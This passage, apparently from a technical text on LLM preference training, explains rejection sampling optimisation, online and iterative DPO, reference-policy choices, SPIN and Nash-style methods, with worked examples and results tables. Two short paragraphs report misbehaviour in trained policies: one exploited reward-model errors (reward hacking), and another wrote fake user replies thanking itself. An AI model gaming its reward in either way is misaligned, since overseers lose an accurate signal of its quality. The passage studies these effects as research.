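DPO trains the policy to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, which is maximum-likelihood estimation. Liu and colleagues treat this as estimating the distribution $\pi^*$, and argue that the estimate should use pairs drawn from $\pi^*$ itself. A public preference dataset doesn't meet this requirement, because its answers come from a mixture of other models, often unknown ones. Pairs sampled from the SFT policy, as in the original outline of DPO, don't meet it either.

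The argument is somewhat loose, because maximum likelihood is a legitimate method on any set of pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a label for any two answers, wherever they came from. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that if preferences follow Bradley–Terry and data is unlimited, the best policy can be the same whatever distribution supplies the pairs. They stress that this result is fragile, since it can fail when preferences don't fit that model.

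The source of the pairs still matters when data is limited. The better argument for RSO is therefore that drawing pairs from near $\pi^*$ focuses the comparisons on the answers that matter most, which are those the trained policy is likely to generate.

### From comparisons to scores

RSO has six steps, given here with the numbers that Liu and colleagues used.

1. Train a pairwise reward model $\rho(x,y_1,y_2)$ on human comparisons. It reads the prompt and both answers, and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first.
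2. Sample 64 candidate answers to each prompt from the SFT policy.
3. Score each candidate by comparing it with a baseline answer.
4. Accept or reject candidates at random, with a probability that depends on the score, until 8 have survived.
5. Group the survivors into four pairs and let the reward model choose the winner of each.
6. Train the policy on these pairs with a DPO or SLiC loss.

The third step turns a comparison into a score. If the baseline answer $y_b$ has reward 0, the Bradley–Terry model gives the candidate a probability $\sigma(r)$ of winning. Solving for $r$ gives the logit of that probability:

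$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\rho(x,y,y_b)}{1-\rho(x,y,y_b)}$$

Liu and colleagues used a random answer from the SFT policy as the baseline. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, changing the baseline would only add the same constant to every reward and wouldn't affect which candidates rejection sampling accepts. A trained network satisfies Bradley–Terry only roughly, so the choice of baseline adds some noise.

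### The acceptance rule

Statistical rejection sampling produces draws from a distribution that is hard to sample by drawing from an easier one and discarding some of the results. Here the easy distribution is the SFT policy, and the target is the ideal policy for the estimated reward:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The method needs a constant $M$ large enough that $M\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is at least $\pi_r$ for every answer. The smallest such constant is the largest ratio between the two distributions, which occurs at the highest reward, $r_{\max}$:

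$$M=\max_y\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\big(r_{\max}/\beta\big)$$

Now draw an answer $y$ from the SFT policy and a random number $u$ evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Accept the answer if

$$u<\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

The intractable sum $Z(x)$ appears in both $\pi_r$ and $M$, so it cancels in the acceptance probability. An answer is drawn with probability $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ and accepted with probability $\pi_r/(M\pi_{\text{sft}})$, so the probability of both is $\pi_r/M$. Since $M$ is the same for every answer, the accepted answers follow $\pi_r$ exactly.

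Take four answers about Paris with rewards 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. Their acceptance probabilities depend heavily on $\beta$.

| Reward | Acceptance at $\beta=0.5$ | Acceptance at $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

The highest reward over all possible answers is unknown, so the algorithm uses the highest among the candidates. It goes through the pool, removes the answers it accepts, recalculates the maximum from the rest, and repeats until it has accepted enough answers. Suppose that at $\beta=0.5$ the first pass accepts only the answer with reward 2. The second pass then uses 1.5 as the maximum, so it is certain to accept the answer with that reward, and it accepts the next two with probabilities 0.37 and 0.05.

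When $\beta$ is close to 0, each pass accepts only the best remaining candidate, so eight passes give the top 8 of 64, the same result as top-$k$-of-$n$ selection. When $\beta$ is very large, the algorithm accepts almost every candidate, so the accepted ones are an ordinary sample from the SFT policy. Liu and colleagues advise a small $\beta$ if the reward model is accurate and robust, and a larger one otherwise.

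The result is only approximate when the candidate pool is finite. Liu and colleagues also sampled the candidates at temperature 0.7 and only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so the accepted candidates follow a reweighted version of a sharpened SFT policy.

### When almost nothing passes

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out the more serious difficulty that the sampler may reject almost every candidate. If a typical answer scores 1 below the best and $\beta=0.1$, the acceptance probability is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. A pool of 64 candidates can't supply 8 answers at that rate. The algorithm still returns 8, because each pass accepts at least the best remaining candidate, but it behaves much like top-8 selection and no longer approximates $\pi_r$ well.

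Their remedy, multi-step RSO, approaches the target through a series of intermediate distributions with gradually smaller $\beta$. Each step draws candidates from the distribution that the previous step approximated. In the example above, eleven steps would raise the acceptance probability at each step to about 40 per cent.

Xiong and colleagues tested both versions of RSO on a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-type model with $\beta=0.1$, using a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. DPO reached an average reward of 2.15, RSO 2.25 and multi-step RSO 2.59. In GPT-4 comparisons on 100 prompts, RSO won 36 times against DPO, lost 30 and tied 34. The small advantage of plain RSO may partly reflect the low acceptance rate. The DPO baseline was also strong, since its pairs came from a fine-tuned copy of the same base model and were close to the policy's own answers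 from the start.

### DPO as logistic regression, SLiC as a support vector machine

Liu and colleagues also showed that the DPO and SLiC losses are two standard ways of fitting one classifier. Each pair is an example with a single feature, the first answer's log-ratio minus the second's, and a label for which answer won. The DPO loss is that of logistic regression, which multiplies the feature by a slope $\gamma$, converts the result into a probability with $\sigma$, and minimises the negative log-probability of the labels. The SLiC loss, apart from its extra SFT term, is the hinge loss of a support vector machine, which is zero for any pair that the classifier gets right by a sufficient margin. In both cases the slope stays fixed and training changes the feature by changing the policy, whereas training an ordinary classifier adjusts the slope.

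The original SLiC loss compares raw log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues subtracted the reference policy's log-probabilities, which gives the variant that Guo and colleagues later used. They also separated the slope $\gamma$ in the loss from the $\beta$ in the acceptance rule, whereas DPO treats the two as one number.

### What changed when the pairs changed

The main experiments used models that are small and old by current standards: a policy with 770 million parameters and a reward model with 11 billion, both from Google's T5 family. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, from a dataset called TL;DR, and answering helpfully in dialogues collected by Anthropic. Liu and colleagues compared three sources of pairs:

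- the human comparisons themselves, as in plain DPO
- answers sampled from the SFT policy and labelled by the reward model, with no rejection step
- answers that had passed the rejection step, again labelled by the reward model

The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against the datasets' reference answers, as judged by a second reward model and by PaLM 2-L, a large Google model. The last three rows all use the DPO loss.

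| Method | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, judge | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST | 46.2 | 34.4 | 30.3 | 15.6 |
| RAFT | 68.5 | 53.8 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Human comparisons | 76.1 | 67.7 | 36.1 | 24.0 |
| SFT samples | 78.1 | 69.0 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| RSO | 82.2 | 71.9 | 59.2 | 41.0 |

On dialogue, RSO beat plain DPO by 17 points according to the judge. Sampling from the SFT policy and labelling with the reward model accounted for 15.6 of those points, and the acceptance rule, which is the new part of RSO, added only 1.4. On TL;DR, the acceptance rule contributed more than SFT sampling, at 2.8 points against 1.3.

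Moving from human comparisons to SFT samples changes the source of both the answers and the labels, so the dialogue result doesn't show that on-policy answers alone caused the gain. The reward model was also fourteen times the size of the policy, so some of the improvement could come from learning from a larger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that judging two answers is easier to learn than writing a good one, so training an explicit reward model makes better use of the same human data. The dialogue gain remained when they trained an 11-billion-parameter policy, as large as the reward model, with judge's figures of 52.8 per cent for human comparisons, 66.8 for SFT samples and 70.3 for RSO. On TL;DR all three were between 85 and 86.1.

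RAFT and ReST did poorly on summaries, and RAFT only matched plain DPO on dialogue. Both ran for one round instead of the usual several, to match RSO, and neither method trains on the answers it rejects. Liu and colleagues did not compare RSO with RLHF, saying they lacked expertise in it.

A reward model can also label answers to prompts that have no human comparisons. Liu and colleagues used one trained on Reddit summaries to build training pairs for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. With the DPO loss, the win rate according to the judge was 37.4 per cent when training directly on the Reddit comparisons, 38.6 per cent with pairs drawn from SFT samples and 39.7 per cent with RSO pairs.

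### Human ratings

Human raters did not fully agree with the automatic measures. For each example, Liu and colleagues showed three raters one answer from each of the three DPO-loss models and asked them to score each answer from 1 to 5 and choose the best.

| Source of pairs | TL;DR, chosen as best | TL;DR, score | Dialogue, chosen as best | Dialogue, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
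| SFT samples | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
| RSO | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |

Human raters ranked RSO first on both tasks. On TL;DR, however, they ranked the SFT-sample variant below plain DPO, whereas both reward models and the judge had ranked it above. The same reversal occurred with the SLiC-type loss. For summaries, raters therefore found the results worse when training pairs were sampled from the SFT policy and labelled with a reward model, and only the version with the acceptance rule did better than training on human data. The sample was fairly small, with 47 raters completing a median of 16 tasks each.

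Another result gives a reason to distrust the reward models. On TL;DR, the policy trained on RSO pairs with the original SLiC hinge loss scored highest under both reward models, but the PaLM 2-L judge ranked it below the one trained with the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, where the policy exploits errors in the reward. The second reward model probably did not expose this because it was trained on the same data as the first.

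### Choosing β and the number of pairs

With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.05, Liu and colleagues tried $\beta=0$, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 in the acceptance rule on TL;DR. The moderate filter at $\beta=0.5$ worked best, beating both top-8 selection ($\beta=0$) and something close to plain sampling ($\beta=5$). They measured this with the same reward model that had labelled the pairs, so it is weaker evidence than the human ratings.

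The best setting, $\gamma=0.05$ and $\beta=0.5$, also departs from the theory. The target policy for a DPO loss with slope $\gamma$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}\exp(r/\gamma)$. At these values, the coefficient on the reward in the exponent is ten times as large for the target policy as for the distribution that supplies the pairs, so that distribution lies between the SFT policy and the target. Drawing pairs from the exact target would require $\beta=0.05$, which did worse.

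The filter discards 56 of the 64 candidates, but using all of them did not raise the win rate, as measured by a judge. The four RSO pairs reached 71.9 per cent, against 68.8 for 32 random pairs formed from the whole pool. A knockout tournament among all 64, in which winners meet again and every match becomes a training pair, reached 71.1 but needed 63 pairs per prompt. Sampling and ranking for RSO took less than 10 per cent of total training time.

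### Offline or online?

Liu and colleagues call RSO offline, but three of them later joined Guo and colleagues in listing it as online and on-policy. Xiong and colleagues also call it offline, because it collects no new human labels during training. Wang and colleagues place it under iterative DPO, which they consider on-policy.

The basic form of RSO is offline because all sampling happens before training. Its pairs aren't strictly on-policy even at the start of training, because the acceptance rule shifts them away from the SFT policy and towards the policy that training is meant to produce. RSO would become online if each round sampled from the updated policy. Liu and colleagues mention using several rounds as a possibility but tested only one.

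### Later work

*Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026), a PayPal study of when a model should reason before it calls a shopping tool, also uses the acceptance rule. Its reward is 1 for a correct call, minus a penalty for long reasoning that grows as the prompt gets easier. The DPO version applies the exponential rule to pairs, so it is more likely to keep a pair with a large gap between its two rewards. The DAPO version filters single answers: it keeps every answer whose reward is at least the group's average, and accepts each of the others with a probability that falls exponentially with how far its reward is below that average. Unlike RSO, neither version aims to sample from the optimal policy.

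Training Qwen3-8B, a 2025 open model, on the filtered pairs with the DPO loss alone gave 63.8 per cent accuracy, and the model reasoned before every call. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers raised accuracy to 89.2 per cent and cut reasoning to 6 per cent of calls. Selecting pairs carefully was therefore not enough to make the DPO loss stable.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) examined the common practice of pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one, and found that drawing more samples did not improve the trained model. RSO avoids such extreme pairs because both samples in a pair have passed the same filter.

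Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, argue for more contrast between paired answers than RSO provides. Some of their pairs contain two ordinary samples from the current policy. In the others, one answer comes from a version of the policy pushed further in the direction training has already taken it, and the other from a version pulled back towards the reference. They prove that, with suitable weights on the prompts, the gradient of the DPO loss points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the true KL-penalised objective. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward model standing in for human labellers, a simplified version of the scheme reduced the labelling and computation needed for iterative DPO by over 40 per cent.

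Sampling mostly good answers separates the best from the nearly best more sharply, but it also concentrates the policy on fewer answers, as Chen and colleagues proved for IPO under certain conditions on the preferences. IPO raises an answer's probability according to its average win rate against the sampled answers. For example, answers with rewards 2 and 1.5 win 88 and 82 per cent of the time against an answer with reward 0, a gap of 6 points. Against an answer with reward 1.5, they win 62 and 50 per cent of the time, a gap of 12 points. Because the proof is for IPO, it applies to RSO's DPO and SLiC losses only by analogy.

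## Online and iterative DPO: comparing the model's own fresh answers

RSO collects all its answers before the policy starts to change, so its pairs become outdated as training proceeds. Online and iterative DPO keep the pairwise loss but generate new pairs during training. Online DPO samples new answers for every update, while iterative DPO samples a large batch, trains on it for a while and then samples again.

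### One update of online DPO

The best-known version of online DPO is OAIF (online AI feedback), which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024. It needs a set of prompts, an SFT model, a pairwise loss and a second language model as judge. One update works as follows.

1. Draw a prompt, such as the question about Paris.
2. Sample two answers from the current policy.
3. Ask the judge which answer is better, once in each order.
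4. Average the two verdicts, and mark the favoured answer as chosen and the other as rejected.
5. Take one gradient step on the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss, with the SFT model as the fixed reference.

In the third step, the prompt numbers the two answers and asks the judge for the number of the better one. The algorithm reads the probabilities that the judge gives to the tokens "1" and "2", rather than a written verdict. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the algorithm averages each answer's probability over both orders. If two answers are equally good but the judge gives 65 per cent to whichever comes first, each answer gets 65 per cent in one order and 35 in the other, which averages to 50.

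Because no gradient passes through the sampling or the judge's choice, an online update takes the same computation as an offline one, apart from producing the pair. In the experiments, each update used 128 prompts, which required 256 new answers and 256 queries to the judge. Both models were from 2023: the policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest PaLM 2 model Google used here, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L.

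### What the human raters preferred

Guo and colleagues compared each online method with its offline version, which trained a model with the same loss on the human comparisons that came with each dataset. Human raters saw answers from both models, scored each answer from 1 to 5 and picked the better one.

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Score, online | Score, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
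| TL;DR, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

In a four-way comparison on TL;DR, raters picked online DPO 58 per cent of the time, offline DPO 7 per cent, RLHF 6 per cent and RLAIF 3 per cent, and the rest were ties. RLAIF is RLHF with a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels instead of human ones.

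The training curves on TL;DR fit the idea that fixed pairs go out of date. Offline DPO improved quickly at first, but its win rate against the SFT model fell sharply after about 3,500 updates. Online DPO overtook it after about 4,000 updates and kept improving. Guo and colleagues used the best checkpoint of each run for the human evaluation, so the decline does not explain the gap in the table.

The model trained with online DPO also wrote longer answers, which raters and judges tend to favour. When Guo and colleagues grouped the summaries by length, its summaries still scored higher than the other models' summaries of similar length.

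Because the labels come from a prompted judge, changing the prompt changes what the policy learns. On the helpfulness task, the policy's answers were about 120 tokens long with the standard prompt, about 90 when the judge was asked to prefer the shorter of two answers similar in quality, and about 40 when it was asked to prefer "very short" answers. Human scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, the last only just above the SFT model's 3.19. In early runs, the policy learned to continue the conversation as the user, adding a line of thanks for its own help. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the judge to count such answers as unhelpful stopped this. With a reward model, either change would have required new comparisons and retraining.

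### Fresh answers or a better labeller?

In the main comparison, the offline runs learned from human labels on older answers and the online runs learned from PaLM 2-L's labels on new ones, so both the labeller and the answers differed. A test with smaller labelling models suggests the labeller accounts for much of the difference in results. The table gives online DPO's win rate on TL;DR, as judged by Gemini Pro, another Google model.

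| Judge during training | Against the SFT model | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

With a judge no larger than the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO nearly two times out of three. The difference was smaller in human ratings, which averaged 3.41 for online DPO and 3.46 for offline DPO. Fresh answers labelled by a weak judge were therefore no better on this task than stale answers labelled by humans. On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as judge beat offline DPO 59 per cent of the time, so a weak judge is sometimes enough.

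The type of labeller also mattered. Guo and colleagues trained another online DPO model using the reward model from the RLAIF run as the labeller. It did better than RLAIF but won fewer than 30 per cent of comparisons with the model that learned directly from the judge. They suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the policy's answers moved away from the reward model's training data.

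### Iterative DPO

Sampling new answers for every update rules out human labellers. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 samples, before the policy's behaviour visibly changed. Iterative DPO pauses training between rounds, so people have time to label a batch and the generation software can run separately from the training software.

Two groups described iterative DPO in December 2023. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary DPO on 10,000 human comparisons. The resulting policy wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. A reward model scored them, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. They then returned to the SFT model and trained it on the old and new pairs together. The win rate against Davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, rose from 50.2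 to 53.6 per cent. The second model trained on up to three times as many pairs and prompts, so the extra data may explain some of the gain.

Xiong and colleagues held the number and source of labels equal in the paper that also introduced multi-step RSO. Offline DPO trained on about 77,000 labelled pairs. Iterative DPO started with 25,000 of them and collected 52,000 more over three rounds, each time comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the initial model. The same 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs for both versions. Iterative DPO reached an average reward of 2.67, against 2.15 for offline DPO, and 2.46 against 1.71 on prompts from a different dataset. In GPT-4 comparisons on 100 prompts, it won 42, lost 13 and tied 45. Newer answers therefore helped, though the GPT-4 result is more independent because the reward model that labelled the pairs also measured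 the reward.

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) is a public recipe that applies the method to Meta's Llama 3 8B. In three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, to 31.3 per cent. Offline DPO reached 22.5 per cent and the SFT model 10.2 per cent.

### Choosing the labeller

The same recipe's performance depends heavily on the labeller. When its developers replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, an older one with a stronger bias towards long answers, the win rate dropped from 31.3 to 20.7 per cent, below that of offline DPO. When they kept their own reward model but subtracted a small penalty for each character, the win rate rose to 38.1 per cent. But on Arena-Hard, which has no length control, the penalty lowered the score from 29.1 to 22.1.

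Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ask why iterative DPO should beat offline DPO even when its reward model learns from the same preference pairs. The reward model can't contain more information about preferences than those pairs do, so sampling and labelling new answers adds no new human judgement. Iterative DPO still won in their experiments with two small Pythia models (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters).

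Zhang and colleagues think this happens because DPO's implicit reward is a poor estimate of the labeller's preferences. A separate reward model, trained from the same SFT checkpoint on the same data, gave probabilities closer to the true ones and judged newly generated answers more accurately. They then used a separate preference model to improve offline training, replacing the all-or-nothing labels on the existing pairs with its estimated probabilities. This needed no new answers, did about as well as iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42 per cent. They accept that on-policy answers probably help too, but some of the improvement usually attributed to fresh answers seems to come from the reward model.

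### How many answers, and which to pair

OAIF samples two answers and uses both, while most iterative recipes sample more and pair the best with the worst. If no answers tie, the best of $n$ samples beats, on average, a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the policy's answers, and the worst beats $1/(n+1)$. The pair therefore sits on average at the 67th and 33rd percentiles with two samples, the 80th and 20th with four, and the 89th and 11th with eight. Most of the extra contrast comes from the first few samples.

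Xiong and colleagues derive the idea from a theory of exploration. In their theoretical algorithm, one answer comes from the best policy found so far, and the other comes from a policy chosen to differ from it where the reward is most uncertain. Nobody can compute that uncertainty exactly for a large neural network, so selecting extreme samples substitutes for it. *RLHF Workflow* adds variety by drawing half the samples at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, and drops any pair whose two answers are identical.

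As in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the reward model overrates. This may be one reason *Finding the Sweet Spot* reports no benefit from more samples when the best answer is paired with the worst. Random pairs avoid this problem, but they often contain two answers of nearly equal quality, so the label is mostly noise.

### Prompts, old pairs and the starting checkpoint

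Each of the $T$ rounds usually gets its own share of the prompts, as in *RLHF Workflow*, so that the policy doesn't train on questions it has already learned to answer. When prompts are scarce, a higher sampling temperature can partly make up for the lack of new ones. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained for six rounds on 8,000 mathematics questions. Progress had almost stopped after three rounds at temperature 0.7, so they raised the temperature to 1.0 for the next two rounds and 1.2 for the last, and accuracy improved again.

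Old pairs take little effort to keep, and both Xu et al. and Xiong et al. mixed them with the new ones. This made the data less on-policy but larger and more varied.

As in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, each round can restart from the SFT model or continue from the latest policy. *RLHF Workflow* continues from the latest policy, which halved training time compared with restarting, with no observed loss of quality.

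### Fixed or reset reference

In theory, the choice of reference policy matters more than any of the choices above, because it changes what the whole procedure optimises. This choice is separate from that of the starting checkpoint. For example, *RLHF Workflow* continues training from the latest policy but keeps the SFT model as the reference throughout.

Suppose that each round trains perfectly. With a fixed reference $\pi_0$ and an unchanging reward, every round has the same solution, $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$ divided by its normalising constant. Later rounds can improve the estimate of this policy but have no reason to go beyond it. If the reference is instead the policy from the previous round, the solution given in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) is

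$$\pi_{t}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". Substituting the same formula for $\pi_{t-1}$, then for $\pi_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start, adds one factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$ per round:

$$\pi_{t}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{0}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(t\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

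After $t$ rounds, the policy is the same as if it had been trained for a single perfect round with a penalty of $\beta/t$. For example, suppose the original policy gives a good answer to a prompt 10 per cent of the time, the good answer has reward 1, every other answer has reward 0, and $\beta=1$. The odds of the good answer start at 1 to 9, and each round that resets the reference multiplies them by $e\approx2.72$.

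| | Fixed reference | Half-and-half reference | Reset reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Round 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Round 2 | 23% | 33% | 45% |
| Round 3 | 23% | 39% | 69% |
| Limit | 23% | 45% | 100% |

When the reference is reset each round, no round moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from that round's reference, but after three rounds its KL divergence from the original reference is 1.0. The penalty limits the drift in each round but not the total. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) says that training with a fixed reference optimises reward minus the KL penalty, while updating the reference optimises the reward alone. Resetting also multiplies any errors in the reward by $t$.

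The middle column uses the compromise from *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), which builds the reference from both policies as $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the original. Each round keeps a share $1-\alpha$ of the movement so far and adds a step of $r/\beta$. The total approaches $r/(\alpha\beta)$, so the policy settles where a single round with penalty $\alpha\beta$ would put it. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, it settles at 45 per cent. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses an update of the same form.

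Each of several rounds is easier than training once with a low $\beta$, even if resetting only lowers $\beta$ in the end and the single run could in principle do the same. A finite sample from the 45 per cent policy contains many more good answers than one of the same size from the 10 per cent policy. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make this point for weighted SFT in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. Further passes over a fixed set of samples cannot recover answers that the set lacks, so they propose sampling again from the updated policy and using that policy as the next reference. They identify the repeated procedure as mirror descent, a standard optimisation method in which each step is penalised for its distance from the last point.

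Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give another reason to reset the reference model each round. In their example, a basic policy-gradient method starts from a model that often produces the best answer. Training steadily raises the expected reward, but the gains come from answers that are good but not the best, and the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero. Recovering takes exponentially many updates. A KL penalty towards the original model does not help, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is too weak to prevent the collapse. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in each round and still lets the policy reach the optimum. Their guarantees cover simplified versions of PPO and GRPO and some squared-error losses, including one that uses pairs of answers. They do not cover the DPO loss, so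 the result is only suggestive for iterative DPO.

### Correct against incorrect reasoning

In mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, a correct solution can serve as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ samples provide such a pair is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

With eight samples, the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect solution is 99 per cent at $p=0.5$ and about 34 per cent at both $p=0.05$ and $p=0.95$. If the recipe takes one pair per problem, a problem with many correct solutions still contributes only one. Easy problems therefore don't dominate the training set as they do in rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

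*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, which Pang and colleagues published in 2024, repeats this over several rounds and adds an SFT term for the chosen solution to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen solution in tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the added term. The term counters the displacement that plain DPO permits. In the earlier Paris example, where Notre-Dame dropped from 20 to 10 per cent and the countryside from 80 to 10, the DPO loss with $\beta=1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.22. With each answer counted as one token and $\alpha=1$, the added term rises from 1.61 to 2.30. The total rises from 2.30 to 2.53, so the combined loss penalizes this change. PayPal's Ada-RS experiments also succeeded only with an added SFT term.

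The plain DPO loss is sometimes enough. Tu and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics. Over six rounds, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2 per cent. Two reinforcement learning projects that used the same base model and about the same number of questions reached 48.8 and 47.7 per cent. Another iterative DPO project, with 200,000 questions, reached 47.0 per cent. Tu and colleagues' run took about a day on four A800 GPUs, while the better of the two reinforcement learning runs took a day and a half on 32 of the faster H100s.

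The scores are too close to rank these methods. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 0.67 points to the average, which is more than the gap between 48.2 and 48.8. In the later comparison led by Xiong and Yao, which used much more training data, iterative DPO trailed GRPO by 7.5 points on the same base model. Tu and colleagues expect DPO to explore too little to keep improving in long, large-scale training.

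They also tested a single round on general-purpose models, with eight samples per problem. Training on pairs of one random correct and one random incorrect solution raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four benchmarks from 56.7 to 63.0 per cent. Choosing pairs with a trained reward model gave between 62.2 and 64.0, so pairing by correctness alone did nearly as well. On MATH, the accuracy of the model's most probable solution rose from 64.2 to 74.2 per cent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, from 87.8 to 87.6 per cent. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without enabling it to solve more of them.

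Llama 3.1 8B hardly benefited, going from 25.4 to 25.7 per cent. Tu and colleagues think this is because it doesn't tend to check and revise its work, as the Qwen models already do. A shortage of correct solutions is probably not the whole explanation, because the Llama model solved 48 per cent of the MATH test problems at least once in eight attempts.

Tu and colleagues also tried updating the labeller, a reward model that scores reasoning step by step, between rounds. After each of three rounds, they had DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, mark the individual steps of the policy's latest solutions, then retrained the reward model on those marks. The policy's average rose from 62.7 per cent in the first round to 65.8 per cent in the third. At picking the best of 64 solutions, the retrained reward model beat the previous round's by at most 1.1 points, so most of the improvement probably came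 from training the policy rather than from updating the labeller.

### SPIN: the human answer always wins

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no labeller. It takes an ordinary SFT dataset, in which each prompt has one human-written answer, and has the policy write a second answer to each prompt. It always treats the human answer as chosen and the policy's as rejected. Training uses a DPO-type loss with the previous round's policy as the reference, and the next round samples new answers to reject.

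In SPIN, the rejected answers are on-policy at the start of each round, while the chosen answers, which humans wrote, are off-policy throughout. At the start of a round, the expected gradient raises the log-probability of the human answers and lowers that of the policy's own answers with equal weight. If the policy already writes exactly as the humans do, these two parts cancel and the policy stops changing. SPIN can get more out of a demonstration dataset than SFT alone, but it aims to imitate the dataset and cannot favour an answer that is better than the human one. Self-rewarding models, by contrast, let the policy judge its own answers.

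### Preferences without a hidden score

Most of the recipes above rely on a reward model or the DPO loss, both of which assume, through the Bradley–Terry model, that every answer has a hidden reward. Several methods drop this assumption and use only the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a labeller prefers one answer to another. They treat alignment as a game between two policies, which a policy wins when the labeller prefers its answer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice, a KL penalty keeps both policies near the reference.

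The difference shows when preferences form a cycle. Suppose labellers prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80 per cent of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50 per cent for every comparison. In the game, an answer's value is its average win rate against the current policy. If the policy writes A 60 per cent of the time and B and C 20 per cent each, C wins 62 per cent of comparisons with the policy's answers, A wins 50 per cent and B wins 38 per cent. The next update favours C because it beats A, which the policy currently overuses. At equilibrium, the policy writes each answer a third of the time, and all three win exactly half their comparisons.

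*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) gives one round of this kind of training in closed form:

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\eta\beta}\;\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)^{1-\eta\beta}\;\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_{t-1}\mid x)\big)$$

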